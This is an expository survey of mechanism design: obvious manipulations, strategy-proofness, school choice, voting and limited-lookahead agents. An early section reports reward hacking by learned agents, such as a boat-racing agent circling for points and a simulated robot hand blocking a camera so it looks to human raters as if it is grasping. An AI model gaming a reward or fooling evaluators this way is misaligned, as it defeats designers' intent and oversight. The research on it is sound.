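# Manipulation of reporting and reward mechanisms by learned agents with limited lookahead

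## Reports, rewards and agents that learn

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions when the participants know things that the designer of the rules does not. A mechanism is a rule that turns the participants' reports or actions into an outcome and, often, payments. Examples include auctions and the clearinghouses that assign medical graduates to hospitals or children to schools. In a reporting mechanism, the designer asks each participant (an "agent", whether a person or a program) for private information, such as what a painting is worth to her. A truthful report states that information accurately, but because the report affects what the agent gets, she may do better by misreporting. A manipulation is a misreport that gives her a better result than the truth would in at least one situation.

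A mechanism is strategy-proof if a truthful report is a best choice whatever the other agents do. The standard example is the second-price sealed-bid auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone hands in one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, takes a bidder who values the item at $40. Write *m* for the highest bid among her rivals, and compare a bid of $40 with any other bid she might make (ignoring ties):

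- If *m* is below both bids, she wins with either and pays *m* with either.
- If *m* is above both, she loses with either and pays nothing.
- If *m* lies between them, the untruthful bid hurts her: $50 against *m* = $45 wins at a loss of $5, and $30 against *m* = $35 forgoes a gain of $5.

So no other bid ever leaves her better off than bidding $40, because her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. This argument fails in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, because bidding somewhat below $40 saves her money whenever that bid still wins.

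Even designers can be wrong about whether a mechanism is strategy-proof. According to Li, Google mistakenly advertised its early auction for internet advertising as strategy-proof, and the American clearinghouse for medical graduates made the same mistake about an earlier version of its algorithm.

### Rewards and reward hacking

A reward scheme scores behaviour rather than statements. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The usual formal description has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value J(π) is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and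 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Training aims to find a policy with a high value.

A reward function rarely captures exactly what its designer wants. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would reject if she understood it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded an agent with the in-game score, which included points for hitting targets along the track. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In another case, people watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera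 and the object, so that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy reward that the designer uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because cleaning the unrewarded kitchen can make up for at most one rewarded room left dirty. The owner may then value two policies equally when the proxy does not, but never prefers the one the proxy ranks lower. Rewarding only the attic is hackable. The robot gets a higher proxy reward for cleaning the attic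 alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0), while the owner prefers the bedroom and the kitchen (2 against 1).

Such safe proxies exist because the robot has only a few fixed policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can mix its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them ranks all policies equally. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test, which starts from a baseline policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the baseline produces, and hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

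Hackability in the strict sense means that a bad policy exists, not that a particular learner will reach it. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes.

An auctioneer and the designer of a reward function face a similar problem. Each cares about something she cannot observe or cannot write down (the bidder's value, a well-run race), so she rewards a signal that the agent controls (the bid, the points). Manipulation changes the signal without changing what it was supposed to indicate. But a bidder has a value for the item before the auction starts, so a truthful bid is one that reports this value, and the right payment rule can make truthful bidding her best choice. A reinforcement learner's payoff comes from the reward function itself, so "honesty" can only mean the behaviour that the designer intended.

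### Four kinds of learned agent

A learned agent gets its behaviour from training on payoffs or data, whereas game theory normally assumes that players solve the game they are playing.

For a regret-minimising learner the yardstick is hindsight. Its regret after T rounds is the total payoff that the best single fixed bid would have earned against the bids its rivals actually made, minus what the learner did earn:

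R(T) = max over b of Σₜ [u(b, rivals' bids in round t) − u(own bid in round t, rivals' bids in round t)]

where u is the payoff from one round. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, call an agent regret-minimising if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. A classic algorithm of this type, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight on every possible bid, draws its bid at random in proportion to the weights, and after each round scales up the weights of the bids that would have done well. The practical setting is online advertising, where an advertiser types in what a click is worth and leaves thousands of auctions to software. Bids in large advertising datasets, Kolumbus and Nisan note, are largely consistent with learning of this kind.

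A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its running estimate of the reward from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After it takes the action, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The bidders that Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulate are simpler still, with one entry per possible bid and no states. Most of the time such a bidder makes the bid with the highest entry, and with a small probability it tries another. It has no model of the auction at all, and it discovers profitable deviations by random experiment.

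When there are too many states to store in a table, programmers train a policy by gradient steps. The policy is a neural network whose adjustable parameters determine the probability of each action. The training algorithm repeatedly samples some behaviour and shifts the parameters slightly to make well-rewarded actions more probable. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a search through a sequence of candidate policies that tends towards higher proxy reward but is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Each candidate differs only slightly from the last, so a hack that raises the proxy reward only after a large change in behaviour is presumably hard to reach. Hacks can still appear abruptly. In some published training runs, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

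Unlike all of these, a language model can read the rules and bid sensibly in the first round, before it has any payoffs to learn from. Its training data almost certainly contain Vickrey's argument, so a truthful bid may come from recall rather than reasoning. Its bids may also depend on how the rules are worded. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) includes a treatment that keeps the second-price rule and changes only the description, presenting the sealed bid as the point at which the bidder drops out of a rising-price auction. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), four models, including the now old GPT-4o, bid below their values in sealed second-price auctions, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. When the price actually rose on a clock, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20.

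Results for one kind of learner may not hold for another. In the simulations in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), choosing first-price or second-price rules did not significantly affect revenue when the bidders were tabular Q-learners. When the bidders were contextual bandits, which choose each bid based on observed information, second-price auctions earned clearly more.

### What "limited lookahead" can mean

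All of these agents might count as having "limited lookahead", but the phrase covers at least three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

Contingent reasoning means comparing two choices separately for each thing the others might do. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction who values an item at $40 but bids $50 to improve her chances is not reasoning this way. She will win more often, but she overlooks that all the extra wins come when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, so she pays more than the item is worth to her. People make this sort of mistake persistently. In a 1987 laboratory experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, which Li summarises, subjects knew their own values and played the same auction format 30 times. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left, the final price matched the second-highest value 76 percent of the time.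 In sealed second-price auctions, which are equivalent in theory, it did so at most 20 percent of the time.

The planning horizon is how many of its own future moves an agent takes into account when it chooses. A shopper who buys every bargain on the way round a market, and has no money left at the stall where she meant to buy dinner, has a short one. Some tasks need none: a person who gets a single turn to pick from a table of goods just takes her favourite. Chess needs a great deal. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, model agents who plan for their next k moves, with k anywhere from zero to infinity, and who may revise the plan at every turn. (The idea is older than that in active systems theory, a Russian school parallel to mechanism design, which according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) has studied limited planning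 horizons since the 1980s.)

A short planning horizon limits an agent much less when it can revise its plans. In an ascending auction with $1 steps, a bidder with a value of $40 can think at a price of $1, "I'll stay in now and quit at $2, and I can't lose." At $2 she thinks the same about $3. She never carries out any of these plans, but she still stops at the right price. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, use a stricter standard, in which the agent commits to its k planned moves and must allow for the worst it might do afterwards. A bidder with a value of $4 who has planned only for the prices $2 and $3 must allow for staying in at $5 and losing $1, while dropping out immediately guarantees zero. They intend the standard for software as well as people, since a program may need more data and retraining before it can plan past its k-th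 move. They also distinguish this k from an earlier measure of how many other agents one can reason about contingently.

The optimisation horizon is how many later steps' rewards are credited to an action during training, which is separate from how far ahead the agent plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted sum of all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues study a short-sighted alternative that credits only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. An agent trained this way is like a trainee cook whose supervisor marks each plate as it leaves the kitchen and never finds out which diners come back. The cook may plan a whole evening's service hours ahead, but nothing in his training pushes him towards meals that bring people back. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about language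 models, which can produce coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict one word at a time. A long optimisation horizon does not guarantee success. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, an agent learning the game Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, and the algorithm then has great difficulty identifying which of them helped.

Experience can stand in for some of these abilities. A multiplicative-weights bidder does no contingent reasoning in advance, but after each round it works out what every other bid would have earned against the same rivals, which is the case-by-case comparison applied to cases that have already happened. The basic Q-learner sees only the payoff of the bid it made. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their simulated first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won, the bidders could update every entry in the table at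 once, and they bid much more competitively. (Google began giving real bidders this information in 2019.)

The simulated agents also had far more experience than the human subjects. After 30 rounds, the people in the 1987 experiment were still far from truthful bidding in the sealed auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each of their simulations for a million auctions. Mechanism design has a category of obvious manipulations, roughly those that a person can spot by looking only at best and worst cases. Reinforcement-learning theory has an "effective horizon", roughly how many steps a learner must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide. Neither concept was developed to determine which deviations a learned agent can find when it lacks some of these abilities but can try things many times.

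## Obvious and non-obvious manipulations

Many mechanisms in daily use are not strategy-proof, yet people seem to game some of them much more than others. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, proposed a definition meant to capture the difference. Take an agent whose private information (her "type") is θ and who considers reporting θ′ instead. Write φ(θ′, r) for the outcome of the mechanism φ when she reports θ′ and the others report r, and u for her payoff, which always depends on her true type. The misreport is an obvious manipulation if at least one of these inequalities holds:

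- Best case: max over r of u(φ(θ′, r)) > max over r of u(φ(θ, r))
- Worst case: min over r of u(φ(θ′, r)) > min over r of u(φ(θ, r))

A mechanism is not obviously manipulable (NOM) if no agent of any type has such a misreport. The two sides of an inequality may reach their extremes at different r, so the comparison requires no contingent reasoning. In a NOM mechanism, according to *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026), truth-telling is both a maximax and a maximin strategy: a pure optimist and a pure pessimist would each be content to tell the truth. (Obvious strategy-proofness makes a much harsher comparison, between the worst result of honesty and the best result of deviating.)

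In a first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 10 who bids 10 gets 0 whether she wins or loses, because if she wins she pays her full value. If she bids 6, she gets 4 when every rival bids less than 6, and 0 otherwise. The worst case is the same for both bids, but the best case rises from 0 to 4, so bidding below her value (shading) is an obvious manipulation. She can see this without knowing what her rivals will bid.

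A uniform-price auction, by comparison, sells several identical units at one price, here the highest losing bid. Suppose there are two units, and a bidder values her first at 10 and her second at 6. Her only rival bids 5 for a single unit. If she bids truthfully, she wins both units at a price of 5 each and makes 16 − 10 = 6. If she instead bids 10 and 0, she wins one unit, the highest losing bid is her own 0, and she makes 10, so she gains by misreporting. But if the rival bids nothing, truthful bidding gets her both units free and a payoff of 16, while the misreport can never earn more than 10. In the worst case she wins nothing either way. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* accordingly lists uniform-price auctions as NOM and pay-as-bid auctions as obviously manipulable.

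### What an agent must know to find one

Troyan and Morrill's main theorem is about an agent who knows which outcomes might follow each report she could make (the report's menu), but not under what circumstances each one follows. Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, repeats the original paper's example of a neighbourhood parents' group. The parents do not understand the school assignment algorithm, but they have kept a record of which preferences families submitted and which schools they got. According to the theorem, such an agent can recognise a misreport as a manipulation exactly when it is an obvious one. She recognises it in the sense that the misreport is a manipulation in every mechanism with the same menus as the real one, since she cannot tell those mechanisms apart.

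*Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) proves a version for groups that also covers a single agent. The argument for one agent is as follows.

If the misreport has a better best case than the truth, then in any mechanism with these menus, the others can behave in some way that gives the agent that best case when it misreports. The agent does better by misreporting there, because even the best case of telling the truth is worse. If the misreport has a better worst case, the agent does better by misreporting when the others behave in the way that gives the truth its worst case, because every outcome of the misreport is better than that.

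For the other direction, suppose neither inequality holds. Then one can build a mechanism with the same menus in which the misreport never helps:

- Outcomes on both menus occur in the same situations under either report.
- Wherever the truth yields an outcome that only its own menu contains, the misreport yields its worst outcome, which is no better than the truth's worst.
- Wherever the misreport yields an outcome that only its own menu contains, the truth yields its best outcome, which is at least as good as anything on the other menu.
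- In all remaining situations, the truth yields its best outcome and the misreport yields its best.

The agent cannot rule out that she is facing this mechanism, so she cannot be sure that the misreport ever benefits her. The construction works as long as the other agents have at least as many possible combinations of reports as there are outcomes that differ for her. Doi and colleagues call this condition mild and show that Troyan and Morrill's assumption of at least three agents is unnecessary.

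The theorem is narrower than the word "obvious" suggests. An agent who finds an obvious manipulation knows that it does better than reporting truthfully in some situation, but not how often that situation occurs or how much she loses by misreporting otherwise.

In the following example of Borda voting, one voter would miss a profitable misreport. Five voters each rank three candidates, who get 2, 1 and 0 points from each ballot, and a random draw settles ties. The voter prefers a to b and b to c, and her utilities are 1 if a wins, 0.6 if b wins and 0 if c wins. She considers moving b, the main rival of a, to the bottom of her ballot.

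| The other four ballots | Honest ballot (a, b, c) | False ballot (a, c, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Three b > a > c, one a > c > b | a 7, b 7, c 1: a and b tie, worth 0.8 | a 7, b 6, c 2: a wins, worth 1 |
| Two b > c > a, two c > b > a | a 2, b 7, c 6: b wins, worth 0.6 | a 2, b 6, c 7: c wins, worth 0 |

The false ballot gains 0.2 in one case and loses 0.6 in the other. If all four other voters rank a first, a wins with either ballot. If all four rank c first, c has at least 8 points and no other candidate can have more than 6, so c wins either way. Both ballots therefore have a best case of 1 and a worst case of 0, and the manipulation is not obvious. A voter who knows only that any of the three candidates can win, whichever ballot she casts, cannot tell that burying b might help.

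### School choice

The best-known contrast is between two ways of assigning students to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, every student first applies to her top-ranked school, and each school permanently admits applicants in order of priority until it is full. Rejected students then apply to their second choices for the remaining seats. Suppose three schools, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have one seat each. A student prefers them in that order and has top priority at Birch. If she reports the truth, in the worst case she is rejected by Ash, Birch has already admitted a student who ranked it first, and she ends up at Cedar. If she ranks Birch first, she is certain to get it. Her worst case improves from her third choice to her second, so the misreport is an obvious manipulation, even though it gives up any chance of Ash.

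Under deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally and can drop them for applicants with higher priority. A student rejected by their first-choice school can therefore still displace a lower-priority student who holds a seat at their second choice. When students do the applying, the mechanism is strategy-proof for them.

When the schools make the offers instead, students can sometimes gain by lying, but not obviously. Suppose there are two students and two schools. The girl prefers Ash and the boy prefers Birch, but Ash makes its first offer to the boy and Birch to the girl. If both students are truthful, each accepts and the procedure stops, so she gets Birch. If she claims that Birch is unacceptable, Birch makes an offer to the boy, he leaves Ash, and Ash makes her an offer. The lie fails if the boy really prefers Ash, because he keeps it and she gets no school. Her best outcome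 is Ash whether she lies or tells the truth (a truthful girl gets Ash when the boy wants neither school, for example), but her worst outcome is Birch if she is truthful and no school if she lies.

Troyan reports that, by a result of Troyan and Morrill, all stable-dominating mechanisms are NOM in this setting. An assignment is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got, and a mechanism is stable-dominating if every student does at least as well as in some stable assignment. His own paper extends the result to the rank-minimising mechanism, which picks the assignment with the lowest average rank (1 for a first choice, 2 for a second, and so on). A truthful student does worst when everyone else submits the same list as she does, so that the popular schools fill up. Misreporting does not protect her, because the others might submit her false list too,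 and she would then face the same competition for schools she likes no better.

Troyan points to plenty of evidence that people commonly manipulate the Boston mechanism, as its label suggests, but not everyone does it well. In Boston, an organised parents' group warned its members against listing an oversubscribed school second, because such a school has usually filled its seats in the first round. Other families kept making that mistake, and some ended up with worse placements. Researchers can't tell from these data how many families lied, because they don't observe families' true preferences. They have to look for choices that would be mistakes under almost any preferences.

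There is less evidence that people refrain from manipulating NOM mechanisms, and Troyan treats this as an open empirical question. He quotes a study of Hungarian school admissions by Ortega and Klein, who cite findings that truthful behaviour can depend more on a mechanism's complexity than on whether it is strategy-proof. These findings are compatible with the Troyan–Morrill theory, but also with the cruder explanation that people lie less when they are confused.

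### When contracts have terms

The result for stable-dominating mechanisms depends on the matching deciding only who is assigned where. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (Arribillaga, Millan and Pepa Risma, 2026) studies a model in which a doctor can sign several contracts, possibly with the same hospital. Hospitals' preferences are fixed and public, so only doctors can lie.

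In one of their examples, a hospital with a single vacancy can offer a doctor one of two contracts, a research post or a clinical post. The hospital likes the research post best, then the clinical post, then hiring a rival. The doctor would happily take both posts, but prefers the clinical one if she can have only one. Under any stable mechanism, she always gets the research post if she reports truthfully, because she and the hospital would both break any arrangement without it. If she declares the research post unacceptable, she always gets the clinical post, which improves both her best case and her worst case.

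In an opposite example, the doctor pretends to want a post she would not accept. The hospital's first choice is to hire her for the research post, its second is to hire the rival, and its third is to hire her for the clinical post, the only one she would accept. If she reports this truthfully, she gets nothing whenever the rival wants the job. If she falsely lists the research post as her second choice, every stable outcome gives her that post, whatever the rival does. A mechanism that makes efficient improvements on stable outcomes then moves her to the clinical post, because she prefers it and the hospital still finds it acceptable, so the false report guarantees her the job she wants.

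The paper also shows that every stable-dominating mechanism is not obviously manipulable (NOM) if each doctor–hospital pair has at most one possible contract. If several contracts are possible but doctors never want more than one with the same hospital, deferred acceptance is still NOM when doctors propose, but can be obviously manipulable when hospitals propose.

Efficient mechanisms that never impose unacceptable contracts have no best-case obvious manipulations in any of these settings. In the proof, all the other doctors refuse every contract. An efficient mechanism must then give the remaining doctor her favourite set of contracts among those the hospitals would accept, and no misreport can get her a better set.

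### Voting, cake and trade

Aziz and Lam (2021) find in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* that most common voting rules are NOM. Their argument relies on veto power, which a voter has if one of her ballots makes it impossible for some otherwise electable candidate to win. If she has no veto, every electable candidate can still win whatever ballot she casts, so all her menus are the same and no ballot can improve her best or worst possible outcome. With at least three voters, nobody has a veto under a rule that always elects a candidate whom all voters but one rank first. This covers plurality with a runoff, the single transferable vote (which eliminates the weakest candidates and passes on their ballots) and any rule that elects a candidate who beats every other head to head whenever one exists. Borda is also NOM with three or more voters.

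The exception they study most is k-approval, in which each voter approves k of the m candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. With n voters, it is obviously manipulable exactly when n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k). For example, suppose three judges are choosing among eight candidates for a prize. Each judge approves six by striking out two, and the candidate with the fewest strikes wins, with ties going to the oldest. Suppose one judge's sixth choice is the oldest candidate and her seventh choice is the youngest. If she honestly strikes her seventh and eighth choices, her sixth choice wins whenever nobody else strikes him. If she strikes her sixth and eighth choices instead, one of her top five must win, because the judges can strike at most six candidates, leaving at least two without strikes, and the youngest loses any tie.

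Obvious manipulations are common when there are few voters and many candidates. Aziz and Lam sampled a million preference orderings for three voters and 30 candidates, and found that 65 percent allowed an obvious manipulation when each voter could reject one candidate, and 95 percent when each could reject four. They note that these manipulations rely on a fixed rule for ties, which lets the voter know in advance which candidate to worry about.

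In cake-cutting, people divide something like land whose parts they value differently, usually by answering questions about where they would cut. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) extends the definition to these procedures and finds that slightly changing the questions in one called "leftmost leaves" makes it obviously manipulable. Researchers disagree about the classic moving-knife procedure, in which a knife slides across the cake until someone calls out and takes the piece. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) proves that it is not obviously manipulable, but notes that Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that it is. The two proofs may well use different models of the procedure, since small changes to the questions can change whether a procedure is obviously manipulable.

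Bilateral trade, with one buyer and one seller, offers a simple example of best-case manipulation. Suppose they trade whenever the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, at the midpoint between the two. A buyer who values the item at 10 gains at most 5 by bidding truthfully, when the seller asks 0 and the price is 5. If she bids 6 against the same ask, the price is 3 and she gains 7. Charging the buyer the seller's ask and paying the seller the buyer's bid removes all incentive to lie, but an outsider then has to fund the difference. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (2022) studies the weaker requirement that no manipulation be obvious. According to Arribillaga and colleagues, later work by Archbold and others shows that ruling out best-case manipulations affects the subsidy differently from ruling out worst-case ones.

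### Where nearly everything passes

Non-obvious manipulability (NOM) is of little help to a designer if almost every mechanism satisfies it. Aziz and Lam point out that plurality voting is NOM, although it is generally considered one of the easiest rules to manipulate. A voter whose favourite is a third candidate with no chance of winning has a good reason to vote for her second choice. But in the best case everyone else also supports her favourite, so this manipulation does not qualify as obvious.

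The problem is worse in housing markets, where each agent owns one house and the mechanism reallocates them. Doi and colleagues consider mechanisms with two modest properties: nobody ends up with a house she likes less than her own, and no two agents would both gain by swapping the houses they got. On almost any reasonable range of preferences, all such mechanisms are not obviously manipulable (NOM). In the worst case for an agent, everyone else wants to keep their own house, so she keeps hers whatever she reports. In the best case, the owner of her favourite house wants hers and everyone else wants to keep their own, so the second property forces the trade she wants. These best and worst cases depend only on the two properties, so the mechanisms can differ only in the cases between them.

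Their remedy is to consider groups. One outcome improves on another for a coalition if at least one member gains and none loses. Among the outcomes a coalition might reach with a given report, the best are those that no other improves on, and the worst are those that improve on no other. A joint misreport is an obvious group manipulation if one of its best outcomes improves on every best outcome of the truth, or if all its worst outcomes improve on some worst outcome of the truth. Of the mechanisms with those two properties, only top trading cycles meets the stronger condition of having no obvious group manipulations. In that mechanism, each agent points to the owner of her favourite remaining house, the agents in each closed loop trade houses and leave, and the rest repeat the process.

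So the group version can discriminate, but whether it still describes agents who find things hard to work out is less clear. If the coalition includes everyone, there are no other reports to be uncertain about. Each joint report then has a single outcome, and every joint misreport that helps someone and hurts nobody counts as obvious. Large coalitions have close to full information by construction, and they also need to agree on what to report. The definition is also not settled. Doi and colleagues cite another 2026 paper that works out the best and worst cases separately for each member of the coalition.

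### Beliefs and probabilities

Troyan argues that relying on extremes is a strength. Weaker notions of truthfulness usually need a model of what agents believe. Bayesian incentive compatibility, for instance, requires that truth be the best choice on average, given a probability distribution over the other agents' types. If the designer gets the distribution wrong, the guarantee may fail. NOM needs no distribution, and people probably notice the best and worst cases first.

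However, the definition does not account for what an agent does know. Strategy-proofness protects against manipulation by agents with perfect information about the others, and NOM protects against manipulation by agents with none. Aziz and Lam suggest studying the cases in between, where voters have prior beliefs. A single opinion poll can show a plurality voter that her favourite has no chance. The parents' group in Troyan and Morrill's example would also have more than menus if it kept a record of every submission and result, because it could count how often each school turned up.

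Whether an agent manipulates also depends on her attitude to risk. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) object that the usual notion of manipulability assumes an agent who either knows the others' reports or is willing to act as if she did. The obvious manipulations above differ in how risky they are without that knowledge. Bidding 6 instead of 10 in the first-price auction can never leave the bidder worse off than bidding truthfully, but the student who ranks Birch first may lose a place at Ash. A cautious student with no information might reasonably stay honest, even though her manipulation is obvious. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* contains a mechanism that is obviously manipulable yet truthful under the paper's notion for risk-averse agents.

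The Borda example shows how much the probabilities can matter. Suppose the four other voters choose their ballots at random, with all six rankings equally likely. Of the 1,296 possible combinations, the false ballot helps in 114 and hurts in 320, and it lowers the voter's average payoff by about 0.09. She does better to stay honest, which is consistent with the label "not obvious", although that label depends on her best and worst cases rather than on these probabilities. If only the two situations in the table can occur, the false ballot raises her average payoff when the favourable one is more than three times as likely as the other. And if the same four opponents cast three ballots of b > a > c and one of a > c > b at every election, the false ballot raises her payoff by 0.2 each time, even though her best and worst cases are unchanged.

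## Recognising that honesty is best

An agent that has found no profitable lie may still not know that none exists. The American clearinghouse for medical graduates now uses an algorithm under which lying almost never helps applicants, and it advises them to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Yet in a survey that Li cites, 17 percent of applicants said they had submitted a different order. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, a mistake that could cost them thousands of euros.

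Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, describes mechanisms in which an agent can rule out every lie without contingent reasoning. Compare the honest strategy S with any other strategy S′, and go to the first point at which the two would have the agent do different things. S is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

min over r of u(S, r) ≥ max over r of u(S′, r)

where r covers everything the other agents might do, given what she has seen so far. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if honesty is obviously dominant for every agent of every type.

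Suppose a bidder in an ascending auction (also called a clock auction) values the item at $10. If the price is $7, dropping out gives her $0, while staying in and planning to drop out at $10 gives her $0 at worst. If the price is $12, dropping out gives her $0, while staying in gives her $0 at best. At each price, the worst result of the honest choice is at least as good as the best result of the alternative.

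In a sealed second-price auction she chooses only once, when she hands in her bid. If she bids $10, she may lose and get $0. If she bids $11, she may win at a price of $3 and make $7. The inequality fails because $7 is more than $0, even though a bid of $10 would also have won at $3. She needs contingent reasoning to see that this case doesn't favour the higher bid.

Li proves that an agent who can't reason contingently can recognise a strategy as dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. In his example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. She knows that going left leads to A or C and that going right leads to B or D. If left gives A whenever right would give B, and C whenever right would give D, then left is always better. But in another mechanism with the same possible outcomes, left might give C when right would give B. An agent who can't tell the two mechanisms apart can't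 be sure that left is best. In general, she can be sure of a strategy only if it is dominant in every mechanism that looks the same to her, and only obviously dominant strategies meet this condition.

This agent is in much the same position as the parents in Troyan and Morrill's example, who know what each report might lead to but not under what circumstances. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder with only this knowledge can't identify a lie that would benefit her, because there is none, but she also can't tell that there is none.

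Obvious strategy-proofness is also useful when agents cannot check how a mechanism works. In an auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. To decide which stations could share the remaining channels, its software had to solve a hard colouring problem on a network of up to 3,000 stations with 2.7 million possible conflicts. Most stations could not check this calculation. But each station only needed to know that it would get falling offers and could quit at any point and stay on the air. Li notes that quitting once the offer fell below the value of the station's rights was obviously dominant, no matter how the software set the offers.

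Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) excludes many mechanisms. Among auctions that sell to the bidder with the highest value and charge only the winner, only ascending auctions are OSP. With three or more agents, no OSP mechanism can reproduce top trading cycles, the house-swapping procedure.

### How many moves the agent has to plan

Li's inequality holds the agent's own later moves fixed and varies only what the others do, so it describes someone who cannot reason about contingencies but can plan her own play without limit. In chess, if White can force a win from some position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. This is an odd result, since real players often miss forced wins that computers have found.

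Pycia and Troyan therefore limit the planning. At each turn, the agent plans her current move and her next k moves. She then compares the worst result of this plan with the best result of making a different move now. Both cases cover everything the other agents might do and everything she might do after the plan runs out. If the plan's worst result is always at least as good, the mechanism is k-step simple. With k = ∞ this is obvious strategy-proofness, and with k = 0 it is strong obvious strategy-proofness (SOSP), in which the agent plans none of her future moves.

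Suppose the price in a clock auction rises in $1 steps and can reach $60, and a bidder who values the item at $40 sees a price of $30. If k = 0, she can't plan to leave later, so staying in risks winning at $60 and losing $20, which is worse than the $0 from dropping out. Dropping out also fails the test, because staying in might win her the item immediately for $30, a gain of $10. Neither action passes, so the auction is not SOSP.

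If k = 1, she can plan to drop out at the next price, which guarantees her at least the $0 she would get by leaving now. Staying in therefore passes at every price up to $40 and dropping out passes above that, so the clock auction is one-step simple.

Few mechanisms other than posted prices meet the k = 0 standard. Pycia and Troyan show that in an SOSP mechanism each agent has essentially at most one move that affects her payoff. The designer can run any such mechanism by approaching the agents in turn and offering each a menu, perhaps with prices. Someone who values an item at $40 and can buy it for $30 gains $10 by saying yes and nothing by saying no, whatever happens later. This holds even for people who expect to make mistakes or change their minds.

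Longer planning horizons give the designer more options. A mechanism that is simple for agents who plan k moves ahead is also simple for agents who plan further, and for any two horizons Pycia and Troyan find settings in which the longer one allows an outcome rule that the shorter one does not. For instance, posted prices can't always sell an item to the person who values it most, because the seller can't distinguish between two people who would both pay $30. A clock auction can, but it requires bidders to plan one move ahead. In single-item auctions, however, a designer can implement the same rules for agents who plan one move ahead as for agents with unlimited planning.

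Longer plans can still matter in mechanisms without payments. Suppose a tenant likes a garden flat best, then a balcony flat, then a basement. A housing office first offers her the balcony flat. If she waits, it offers her the basement, and if she waits again, she can choose between the garden flat and the basement. Waiting twice and taking the garden flat is obviously dominant, but a tenant who plans only one move ahead can't see this on her first turn. If she plans to wait and then take the basement, she does worse than with the balcony flat. If she plans to wait twice, her plan doesn't cover the last choice, so she has to allow for picking the basement by mistake. One-step simplicity excludes mechanisms like this, in which the best outcome an agent can secure at her next turn may be worse than one she has already turned down.

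Pycia and Troyan's agents can replace their plans at every turn, whereas Ferraioli and Ventre's commit to the k moves they have planned and assume the worst about what follows. Ferraioli and Ventre find that each additional planned move makes a difference. They study mechanisms that use payments and otherwise decide only whether each agent is selected, for example as a winning bidder. Each agent's type is a single number. Such a mechanism is simple for agents who plan k moves only if each agent answers at most k + 2 questions. If an agent answers all k + 2, the last question can leave her own result undecided for at most one of her possible types.

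This limits how finely an auctioneer can sort bidders. She has to ask a question each time the clock stops, so if she can ask only a few, the clock has to skip some possible values. If the values are far apart, she may then choose a much worse set of winners.

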